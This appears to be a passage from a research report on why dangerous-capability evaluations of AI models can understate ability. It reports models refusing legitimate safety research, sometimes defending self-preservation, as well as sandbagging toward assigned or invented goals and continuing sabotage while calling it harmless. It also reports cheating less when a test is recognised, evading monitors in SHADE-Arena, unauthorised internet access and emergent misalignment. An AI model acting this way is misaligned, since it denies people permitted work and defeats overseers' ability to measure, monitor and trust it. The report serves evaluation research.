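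Without such assumptions the team can only give a range. The model solved 21 tasks, failed 9 and refused 70, so it might be able to do anywhere from 21 to 91. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which gives the upper end of such a range. The range is as wide as the refusal rate, and the team can narrow it only by getting the model to attempt more tasks or by testing a version that refuses less.

### How willing models were to help with safety research

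Two studies by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much willingness varies across models and topics. Both measure propensity, not capability.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether GPT-5 and three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. The Anthropic models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, called Opus 4.5 Preview in the paper. The researchers used Petri, an open-source program, to have another model play the user and make up the tool results, and they added a harness that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

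Each scenario combined four choices. The first was the purpose of the research, which could be safety-related (making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or less quick to report people to the authorities) or general (making a model better at mathematics). The second was the activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor. The third was whether the research was on the tested model itself or on another model, and the fourth was whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

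The researchers found no sabotage. A grader model flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals.

The two models gave several reasons. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, saying, for example, that self-preservation can be valid or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. They also said that an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. At other times they said the task was too broad because it would directly change production models or training data, and they offered recommendations instead of doing it.

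The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Making the tested model the subject of the research had no overall effect on the refusal rate, though some refusals cited it as a reason. When allowed to reason before answering, Opus 4.5 Preview refused somewhat less often, but Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate hardly changed. In some transcripts, Opus 4.5 Preview considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking.

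The test also caused some of the refusals. The researchers had told the model playing the user to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks objectionable. It turned one task about mathematical performance into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of explaining it. When the researchers removed this pressure, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more.

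Anthropic reproduced the refusals with its own set of reasonable requests for help with safety research. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of them, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Anthropic found that the refusals were often easy to avoid by changing the prompt. They seemed to come from wording that is common in attempts at misuse, such as a long, unrequested justification. But justification can also help. When Sonnet 4.5 refused to help an AISI researcher with a real project, the researcher added a list of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, and the model complied. Opus 4.5 Preview refused the same request even with the list.

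UK AISI's later study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In each of its 297 scenarios, the model had to complete a whole task on its own. The institute again found no spontaneous sabotage, and this time Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

If each scenario was run once and the runs were independent, finding no sabotage in 297 runs puts the rate in scenarios like these below about $3/297 \approx 1\%$, with 95% confidence. If the model behaves the same way in real use, that bounds how often it would choose sabotage, but not how well it could carry out sabotage.

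Part of the later study does give some evidence of ability. The institute gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun, to see what it would do next. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases while its own reasoning showed otherwise, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. So Mythos Preview can at least produce a misleading report, although the tests for spontaneous sabotage had given no sign of this. These results don't establish whether such reports would fool a careful reviewer.

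Refusals leave gaps in what a capability test measures. Suppose a team had used Opus 4.5 Preview to measure how well models can design monitors for other models. Many of its failures would have been refusals, concentrated in particular topics, and its answers on other topics would have been a poor guide to what it could do on the refused ones. The team also couldn't have assumed that a fuller explanation in the prompt would make the model more willing.

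### Partial effort

A model can also accept a task and do it badly, which a count of refusals will miss. Suppose the model that can do 60% of the tasks now refuses none of them but stops early on 40 of the 100, which halves its chance of success on those. It solves $60 \times 0.6 + 40 \times 0.3 = 48$ tasks. Its attempt rate is 100%, so dividing by that rate leaves the score at 48%, just below a 50% threshold that the model would have passed with full effort.

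*Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, an informal experiment on older models, shows the problem on a small scale. The experimenter asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones of the same length and technical level. Adding "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse, but its output was degraded or incomplete, so counting only refusals would have made it look fully cooperative. The experiment was quick and had three runs, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

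Souly and colleagues saw something similar when models worked without a user. The harness gave the models a tool for reporting that they had finished, and Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often used it without having attempted the task. A scoring script that only checks for a submission and grades it would record these runs as ordinary failures. If a model stopped work without using the tool, the harness sent it a message to continue. After two or three of these messages, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and completed it. The attempt rate therefore depends partly on how many such messages the harness sends before ending the run.

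Even developers struggle to explain some drops in performance. Anthropic found eight tasks on which Opus 4.6's performance declined, including two CBRN tasks with very few refusals. After a brief investigation, the company attributed the drops to harmless variation in behaviour but said it did not clearly understand them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests comparing results on dangerous tasks with results on related harmless ones and investigating any mismatches. This can catch partial effort that doesn't show in the wording of the answers, unless the model underperforms equally on both kinds of task.

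### Recognising the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can lower a score if the model concludes that the situation isn't real or that the testers want it to fail. Testers can look for it by counting how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, or by asking the model to distinguish tests from real use.

Souly and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

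The researchers also asked the models directly to tell real sessions from simulated ones, with less reassuring results. They took real coding sessions from their own institute and reran the same tasks in their simulated environment. The Claude models could barely tell the two apart. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the stakes were higher than in ordinary work, and a more realistic environment doesn't remove that clue. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably have the same problem, since a question about making a pathogen more dangerous stands out in any setting.

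The evidence is less clear on how much awareness of being tested changes capability scores. Anthropic found patterns in Opus 4.6's internal activity that distinguish prompts describing a test from prompts describing ordinary use, and weakened them while the model worked. The model's scores on two sets of questions about practical biology did not change significantly. In simulated conversations, weakening one of the patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. This suggests that awareness affected this model's willingness to misbehave more than its skill.

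The biology result is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic doesn't use these tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, so the model had less reason to hold back. Weakening the pattern also doesn't remove all of the model's awareness that it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, it nearly eliminated the suspicion the model expressed in words, but the model's internal activity still showed unspoken suspicion at a fairly high rate.

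A model may also suspect a test because something is wrong with the task. During training, Opus 4.6 had to use an empty database and wondered whether this was a test scenario. It had the same suspicion when it had to prove a theorem it believed was false. A model that concludes it is being tested may reasonably stop trying, so a bug in the test can cause a failure that looks deliberate.

There is clearer evidence that a model can adjust its behaviour to what testers seem to want. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. The trained model often cheated on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated significantly less when the prompt presented the task as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often included the statement that not cheating was the desired behaviour in that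 test. The original snapshot's rate of cheating did not change significantly with that prompt. An obvious test for cheating would therefore have understated how often the trained model cheated without such a prompt.

### Tests of deception and subversion

Anthropic discussed deliberate underperformance in its risk report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report gives two broad motives, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces.

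A model's reluctance to be dishonest is a particular problem for tests of deception. If a developer successfully trains a model to be honest and then measures how well it deceives, the model may score low because it is reluctant to deceive, and better training would lower the score further. A less aligned version might show the ability. But switching versions may not remove a misaligned motive for scoring low, since even a model trained to comply with every request could underperform to avoid monitoring.

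Suppose a model could deceive its overseers in 40% of cases if it tried, but it tries in only 5%, so it scores 2% on a deception test. A copy that someone has retrained to try in 90% of cases scores 36%, although it has learned nothing new about deception. The score could also rise in the developer's next model if that model had the same ability but weaker honesty training. Testers who saw only the original model's score would have had no warning of either increase.

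Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can end up without a usable result. One test, Subversion Strategy, is meant to measure whether a model can take a harmful action so rarely that testers miss it before release, yet still succeed once the model is in use. Anthropic found the model "clearly under-elicited", enough to undermine its confidence in the value of the results, and had no alternative test of this ability ready. Anthropic gives no cause, so the problem could have been the set-up, the model's willingness or both.

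Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which covers Claude Opus 4, already included a caveat that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities. The caveat applied to Subversion Strategy, among other tests. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability this test measures, because a model that wants to subvert its overseers has an incentive to fail it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the test can no longer serve as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

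Anthropic had more evidence from another test, SHADE-Arena. Each task combines a long ordinary job with a harmful side task, and the instructions explicitly tell the model to do both without raising the suspicion of a weaker model monitoring it. Opus 4.6 succeeded unnoticed in 18% of cases when the monitor could read its reasoning, 16% when Opus did no extended reasoning, and 46% when it could plan on a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Anthropic treats 46% as an approximate upper bound on how often the model could succeed in this test with the best elicitation.

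The scores in the other settings also helped Anthropic interpret the 16%, which was lower than the scores of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not refused and had almost certainly not sandbagged, since it scored high elsewhere. Those high scores are good evidence against a general reluctance to do the side tasks, but weaker evidence against a reluctance that appears only in one setting. The 46% is an upper bound only if the model was trying as hard as it could.

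Anthropic's August report relies heavily on low scores on such tests. According to Mowshowitz, its argument about misalignment starts from the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that they do badly at hiding their reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during deployment, which doesn't require a realistic test.

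### When the aligned model is the right one to test

Testing the released model is right when the team wants to know what that model will do. If AISI had looked for spontaneous sabotage in a helpful-only version, it would have learned little about the assistants that Anthropic's researchers use. Similarly, the 18% in the first example needs no correction if the question is what ordinary users can get from the product.

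However, the 18% figure applies to a user who accepts the first refusal. Sonnet 4.5 stopped refusing after a page of explanation, and some models did so after two or three automatic messages. A persistent user may therefore get much more than that without changing the weights, so even a test of the released product should include attempts to persuade the model.

Newer models refuse less. In UK AISI's scenarios, refusals fell from frequent to near zero within a few model releases, so the objection that refusals distort the score is much weaker for safety research. It remains strong for weapons, where the developer wants the model to refuse. Opus 4.6 refused far fewer safety research requests than its predecessors, but its later safety-trained checkpoints still had high refusal rates on three of the CBRN tasks. Fewer refusals also don't reduce evaluation awareness. In the later study, UK AISI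 found that every model could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked.

Less restricted models can do damage during the test, which is the strongest reason for caution about them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run them without cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a misconfigured outside test environment let them reach the internet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the incidents only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. In a separate incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. It was also running without cyber safeguards, but the testers had connected it to the internet on purpose.

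Anthropic describes these models as lacking cyber safeguards, not as helpful-only versions, so the incidents are indirect evidence about the danger of reduced safety training. They do show that a test environment intended to be closed may not be. Teams running hacking tests therefore have reason to check the isolation independently and watch the runs as they happen. The incidents give less reason to avoid a less restricted model when the test uses only written questions and the model has no tools, although its answers may still need protection.

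## Faults of helpful-only models and how to check for them

A helpful-only model improves a capability test only if its training removed the refusals and changed nothing else. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, reports side effects in all five of the existing models it tested. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other two were based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Jinx 32B is a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and the other is an "abliterated" copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Abliteration finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent that direction.

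The tests measured behaviour rather than skill, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Fault | Where it appeared | Likely effect on a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, to some extent Opus 4.5 | Too low |
| Regret after complying | Sonnet 4.5, Jinx | Too low on long tasks, if the model stops partway |
| Broader misalignment | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, more rarely Sonnet 4 | Unclear, probably too low |
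| Agreement with delusions | Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, Jinx, abliterated Qwen | Too low if the task contains a false premise, too high if the model judges its own work |
| Ignoring an instruction to refuse | Most of the five | Small, except in tests of stealth |
| Sandbagging for an assigned goal | Opus 4.5 | Too low |
| Political censorship | Jinx, abliterated Qwen | Too low on the censored topics |

### How each fault could distort a result

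The researchers measured refusals mainly with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Most of the models complied with almost all of them, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused. Refusals lower a helpful-only model's score just as they would the released model's, and the "helpful-only" label makes the problem worse because a team that believes its model refuses nothing will read the remaining failures as inability.

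After a model had complied with a harmful request, the researchers asked it about its answer. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often rejected their own answers as inappropriate. This doesn't affect the result of a test with one question and one answer, but in a long hacking task the model keeps returning to its earlier work and might abandon it. Anthropic saw something similar in the final, safety-trained version of Claude Mythos Preview. In five runs of a task that involved jailbreaking another model, it submitted a good answer and then refused on ethical grounds. The refusal came too late to affect the score, but a refusal halfway through could have reduced it to zero.

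*Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. On eight open-ended questions often used to detect it, Jinx suggested crimes, said it wanted world domination and occasionally invented a system instruction to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4's lapses were much rarer and milder. It mostly said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, an older model, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training. In about half of those answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life.

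A harmful answer to a harmless question is usually also wrong, which slightly lowers the capability score. A model that tends to resist restrictions may also hide an ability if showing it would lead to more of them. Propensity scores will instead be too high, because a misaligned helpful-only model will misbehave more often than the product does.

A model's tendency to agree with delusions can affect its results on hacking or biology tasks, because many practical tasks involve a mistaken user. If someone blames the wrong reagent for a failed experiment, a model that agrees will give poor advice. The same tendency could inflate a score when the model has to decide whether its own attack worked.

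Most of the five models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. Their training seems to have broken their ability to refuse instead of making refusal depend on instructions. This matters little for testing most skills, because testers rarely ask a helpful-only model to refuse. But a stealth test may require the model to pass for an ordinary assistant, and a model that can't refuse harmful requests would be easier to catch.

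The sandbagging test used simple arithmetic, which these models can do. The system prompt gave the model a goal, and a file it read suggested that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than safety-trained Opus 4.5, but the other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their safety-trained counterparts, or less often. In its reasoning, safety-trained Opus often recognised the set-up as an evaluation and rejected it, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This looks more like excessive obedience to the prompt than an independent tendency to underperform. It still makes a capability test unreliable when the prompt assigns a goal, as prompts in tests for scheming often do.

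Counting refusals is not enough, as the censorship results show most clearly. Qwen models avoid or slant answers on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. One of the researchers later posted figures for the models when they reasoned before answering. The original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of these questions and gave the party's line on another 72.5%. The abliterated copy refused none and gave the party's line on 96.5%. Removing the refusals uncovered a second trained response, and the share of uncensored answers fell from 6.5% to 3.5%. A script that counted only refusals would have recorded a complete success. Jinx censored 55% of its answers, and none of the three Claude models censored more than 7%.

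### What simple training against refusal does

The researchers didn't know how most of these models had been trained, so they made their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They first fine-tuned each model on examples of complying with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance. They mixed in math problems to preserve general ability.

This simple recipe reproduced many of the faults. The new models showed some misalignment, which generally increased during training. They very often expressed regret, agreed with delusions and ignored instructions to refuse. The altered Haiku was only subtly misaligned, often wishing for greater capabilities. Training only in English also raised compliance with harmful requests in Chinese, so the loss of refusals generalised well.

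Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still refused harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that the compliance examples caused the misalignment, but the control covered only fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

Harmless data can apparently amplify a fault that a model already has, though not create one. When OpenAI fine-tuned a slightly misaligned helpful-only version of GPT-4o on some harmless data written by people, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original level. The extra bad answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. The control started from safety-trained models, which may explain why its result was different. OpenAI also trained its reasoning model o3-mini with rewards for incorrect information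 or vulnerable code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. A team that trains a helpful-only model further to bring out a skill should therefore check it again afterwards.

The choice of compliance examples matters too. The researchers got different amounts of misalignment depending on which of three models wrote the answers to the same prompts, though they call these experiments cursory. A reader who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that plain, neutral answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. This evidence is informal, but writing the examples in a neutral style takes little effort.

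### Training on a written character

To fix this, the researchers described the character they wanted instead of only rewarding compliance. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant, which covers, for example, obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals and answering politically sensitive questions objectively. They then added conversations about the constitution to both stages of training. During reinforcement learning, another model judged whether the answers followed the constitution. The judge didn't see the model's reasoning, so the training put no direct pressure on that reasoning.

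Between the two stages, a second version of the recipe trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The aim is for the model to learn the character from text about it, much as it learns facts in pretraining.

Both versions reduced misalignment, regret and censorship, and made the models better at refusing when told to. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high. To check whether the misalignment now appeared only after harmful requests, the researchers gave the models such requests and then asked questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The models trained on documents became slightly worse after the harmful requests but remained much better than other helpful-only models.

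Neither version stopped the models from agreeing with delusions, even though part of the training was meant to. The models also remained more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first, so a team that tests a model without reasoning needs to check it that way too. The document-trained Haiku also hadn't fully adopted the helpful-only character. When the researchers asked which kind of training it had received, it often described itself as helpful, honest and harmless.

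Adding the documents also made sandbagging worse. On the arithmetic test, these models underperformed significantly more often than either the safety-trained models or the other helpful-only ones, and they wrote in their reasoning that a good result would hinder their goal. They occasionally did this even when the prompt assigned no goal, inventing one such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge. This is more worrying than what Opus 4.5 did, because a tester can't remove an invented goal as easily as one in the prompt.

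The version without documents therefore looks better for capability tests, even though its character is less consistent. Its reasoning reads oddly because the altered Haiku often cites its constitution or states that no safety deliberation is needed. Reviewers should not take such lines as signs of sandbagging.

### Base models as a substitute

Using a base model does not avoid all these problems, because it can refuse harmful requests even without training to refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions on average, compared with 90% for the chat models made from them. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless ones.

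These refusals may come partly from the training data. Modern pretraining sets can include ChatGPT's output, synthetic conversations or text that developers have filtered for safety. But LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful instructions, even though its web data predates ChatGPT. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, another model with well-documented training data, refused 13%. When the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request. A base model continues the text it receives, and in ordinary writing a polite assistant would probably refuse to help with a crime.

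Some of these refusals are especially misleading in a capability test. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened LLaMA 1's own refusal pattern, the model often responded that it didn't understand the request or was incapable of carrying it out. Pythia also gave many such answers. Someone reading those transcripts could conclude that the model lacks the ability, although it might have continued a differently worded prompt without difficulty.

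Base models also follow instructions poorly. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the experimenters slightly changed the labels in its prompt, and LLaMA 1 sometimes repeated the instruction too. A low score on a long task with tools would therefore be weak evidence that such a model lacks the knowledge the task requires.

These models are small and old, but *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* offers newer evidence. The researchers taught several open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. Training against refusal often produced more misalignment in base models than in safety-trained ones. A helpful-only model made from a base model can therefore still have refusals or misalignment. For most tests of skill, though,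 the raw base model is a worse subject than a helpful-only model made from either a base model or a safety-trained one.

### An acceptance test

A team can check a helpful-only model before relying on its low scores. The pass marks below are suggestions, not an established standard, and a team should set its own before looking at any results.

| Check | Sample | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
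| Refusals in the experiment's own domain | 200 tasks | At most 3 refusals, whole or partial |
| Parity with the safety-trained model on harmless tasks of the same kind | 400 tasks, both versions | 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 5 points |
| Effort on tasks with a stated conflict | 300 easy problems in each condition | Score falls by at most 3 points |
| Reading of its reasoning | 300 transcripts | No confirmed case of deliberate underperformance |

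**Refusals.** If a model refuses three of 200 tasks, its true refusal rate is below about 4%, with 95% confidence. The tasks need to come from the same domain as the experiment, because a low refusal rate on general harmful requests may not hold in virology. SecureBio reports refusals for individual tests, which allows this check. On its test of practical laboratory techniques, one pre-release checkpoint refused nothing and scored 56.2%, while Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the questions but did better on those it answered. The team should also check which tasks the model refused, because three refusals among the ten most dangerous tasks could hide the ability the team is looking for, even though three spread over all 200 would have little effect.

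**Parity.** Both versions of the model attempt the same harmless tasks, with the same tools and harness as in the real experiment. Suppose there are 400 tasks, and each version solves 26 that the other fails. The difference in their scores is zero, with a standard error of $\sqrt{52}/400 \approx 1.8$ points. The 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way, which rules out a loss of 5 points, so the helpful-only version passes. If the versions still disagreed on 52 tasks, it would pass at 1 point behind but fail at 2. A loss of 5 points doesn't affect the conclusion when the model scores 20% against a threshold of 50%. It could at 46%, so the team would then need a stricter mark and more tasks.

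A helpful-only model that passes these checks may still score lower than the production model. On SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, Anthropic found that the helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos Preview did slightly worse than the production model, even though the production model refused some of the tasks. A team should therefore run both versions and use the higher score before claiming that an ability is absent.

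**Effort.** The test should use arithmetic problems and problems from the experiment's own domain, all easy enough that the model normally solves nearly all of them. The model attempts them with no warning, with a document warning that a high score will lead to retraining, and with the same warning plus a goal that retraining would obstruct. On 300 problems, the pass mark allows nine extra errors. The warning-only condition matters more than the one with a goal, because many models will recognise a dangerous capability test and guess what a high score might lead to. A drop in score that appears only when the prompt assigns a goal should disqualify the model if the experiment's own prompts assign one. Otherwise, the team can record the drop and continue.

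Anthropic's check of Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example to follow. The company had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts, as it had for Opus 4.6. This time, 597 of them came from a helpful-only version. A researcher reviewed every transcript that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 for generally concerning behaviour.

This selected 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts, none from the helpful-only version. Only one showed behaviour related to sandbagging. The model had found a way to cheat and chose a less impressive result to avoid looking suspicious. In four others, the model gave up a better score because getting it would have meant cheating, so a deliberately lower score isn't always sandbagging. The helpful-only transcripts all came from biology tests and the rest from other subjects, so the comparison doesn't show that helpful-only training made sandbagging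 less likely.

Anthropic repeated the check in September 2026 with 500 transcripts from a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1. None scored above 1 for sandbagging. In one, the model made malformed tool calls and its output degenerated into gibberish, which should be classed as a broken run. A person should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the grading model didn't flag, and in some of them ask the model what it thinks of its own answer. Asking takes little effort and can reveal regret like that expressed by Jinx and Sonnet 4.5.

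If a review of 300 transcripts finds no confirmed case of sandbagging, the rate of visible sandbagging is probably below about 1%. Hidden sandbagging can go undetected by all four checks, and training against refusals failed to remove it in the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues. If a model fails a check, the team can't treat low scores as evidence that the model lacks the capability until they have repaired the fault or found another version. The model's high scores are still useful if someone other than the model has verified the successes.

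## The access an experiment needs, inside and outside the company

Checking a helpful-only model requires the model itself and other things that only its developer can supply. An outside team has to ask for them, and even a team inside the company may have to argue for them when a release is close. The team should start with the claim it hopes to make and work out what access that claim requires.

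A team needs much more access to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One confirmed success from an ordinary account is enough to show the ability, but each kind of access the team lacks leaves another way for the test to have missed it.

Suppose a team starts out thinking that a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it. A model without the ability always scores low. A model with the ability scores low with probability $q$, the chance that the test misses it. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability is

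$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{low score}) \;=\; \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q+0.5} \;=\; \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If the team could only send prompts to the released product, $q$ might be 60%, which leaves a 37.5% probability that the model has the capability. If better access brings $q$ down to 10%, the probability falls to about 9%. These values are invented, and nobody can measure $q$ exactly, but a team can say which explanations for a low score its access lets it address.

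| Access | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chains of thought | The model gave up, misread the task or chose to fail | Reasons that the model didn't write down |
| Helpful-only version | The model refused | The faults of that version |
| Fine-tuning | The model was sandbagging, or a thief could train the ability back | Whether the training taught something new |
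| Weights or internal activity | The ability is there but prompts don't reach it | What ordinary users could get |
| The company's harness and settings | The set-up was poor | Better set-ups that nobody has found |
| Training information | Training hid the ability or made the reasoning look innocent | Whether the company's account is accurate |
| Time | The runs broke and nobody repaired them | Faults that nobody noticed |

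### What each kind of access adds

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Companies often show customers only a summary, so outsiders need permission to see the raw text. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had an AI system review GPT-5's raw reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and uncovered many cases of cheating.

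This evidence is weaker if the company has trained the reasoning to look innocent, or if the model can do the important thinking without writing it down. Evaluators can't determine by prompting whether the company has done such training. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), METR's 2026 work relied partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also used information about the models' architecture, which implies that they can't carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them out. Even if the companies' statements are honest, a company could have rewarded innocent-looking reasoning by accident without knowing it.

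Information about training data helps a team decide what score to expect. A low virology score is unsurprising if the developer removed most virology papers from the data, but the team should suspect the test if the data contained many virology papers.

Using a helpful-only version of the model avoids most refusals. Supporting a claim about what someone who stole the model could do also requires fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a good way to look for sandbagging too, as Taylor and colleagues showed in an auditing game. The company has to switch off any filters on the training examples, because they may reject the dangerous material the experiment needs.

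Seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal an ability too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose the answer to a test question is one particular command, and the model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of writing it. A team that samples 100 answers has about a 5% chance of seeing the command even once. With access to log-probabilities, the team can give the model the correct command and add up the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it:

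$$\log P(y\mid x) \;=\; \sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

This gives the 1 in 2,000 directly. The method works for short answers that the team already knows. A hacking task can have many solutions, so the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound on the model's chance of success.

With access to the weights, or to an interface that exposes the model's internal activity, the team can alter that activity while the model works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed.

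A company can also tell evaluators about its own elicitation without handing over much. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI confirmed, among other things, that it had shared any techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance". This guards against a large gap between the company's harness and the evaluators', but a tool that raises a score from 40% to 55% might not count as a drastic improvement, even though it would move a model past a 50% threshold. Evaluators should therefore ask for every technique that could change their conclusion.

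### Three access levels and the EU requirement

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because companies and evaluators had no common way to describe access. They define three levels, AL1 to AL3, that cover both access to the model and information about it, and match each level to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign.

| Level | Model access | Information | When they suggest it | Standard in the EU Code |
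|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools make such access workable | "More innovative" processes |

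*Black-box* access lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. It can also include raw chains of thought, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to switch off the safety classifiers. *Grey-box* access adds log-probabilities, a limited view of the model's internal activity and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. *White-box* access lets evaluators see and change all of the model's internal activity, train it towards an objective they choose and inspect the classifiers directly.

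At the minimal level, the company shares the system prompt, the tools the model can use, a list of safeguards and brief assurances about its internal tests. The system prompt alone can show whether the model failed a dangerous question because its operator had told it not to answer. At the next level, the company also describes its test methods and sample sizes and says what share of its training data has both harmless and harmful uses. At the comprehensive level, it provides full internal test reports and transcripts of attempts to break the model, and allows controlled searches of the training data.

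For someone trying to show that a capability is absent, the biggest difference is between AL1 and AL2, because fine-tuning begins at AL2. Without fine-tuning, an evaluator can't say much about what someone who stole the model could do with it. "Black-box" covers both a team that had only the guarded product and a team that had a helpful-only version with raw reasoning. The second team can conclude far more from a low score, so a report should list what the evaluators had as well as their access level.

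The advice on when to use AL1 has a weakness, because the evaluation is often supposed to establish whether systemic risk is low, and an update that looks minor can bring a large change. Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump on the situational awareness challenges is an example. A company that had treated that model as a minor update would have offered the least access when it was most likely to be wrong about the model.

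The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the Code doesn't specify which kinds of access each involves. Charnock and colleagues matched the three standards to the three levels based on their own reading, and they expect that the standards may change.

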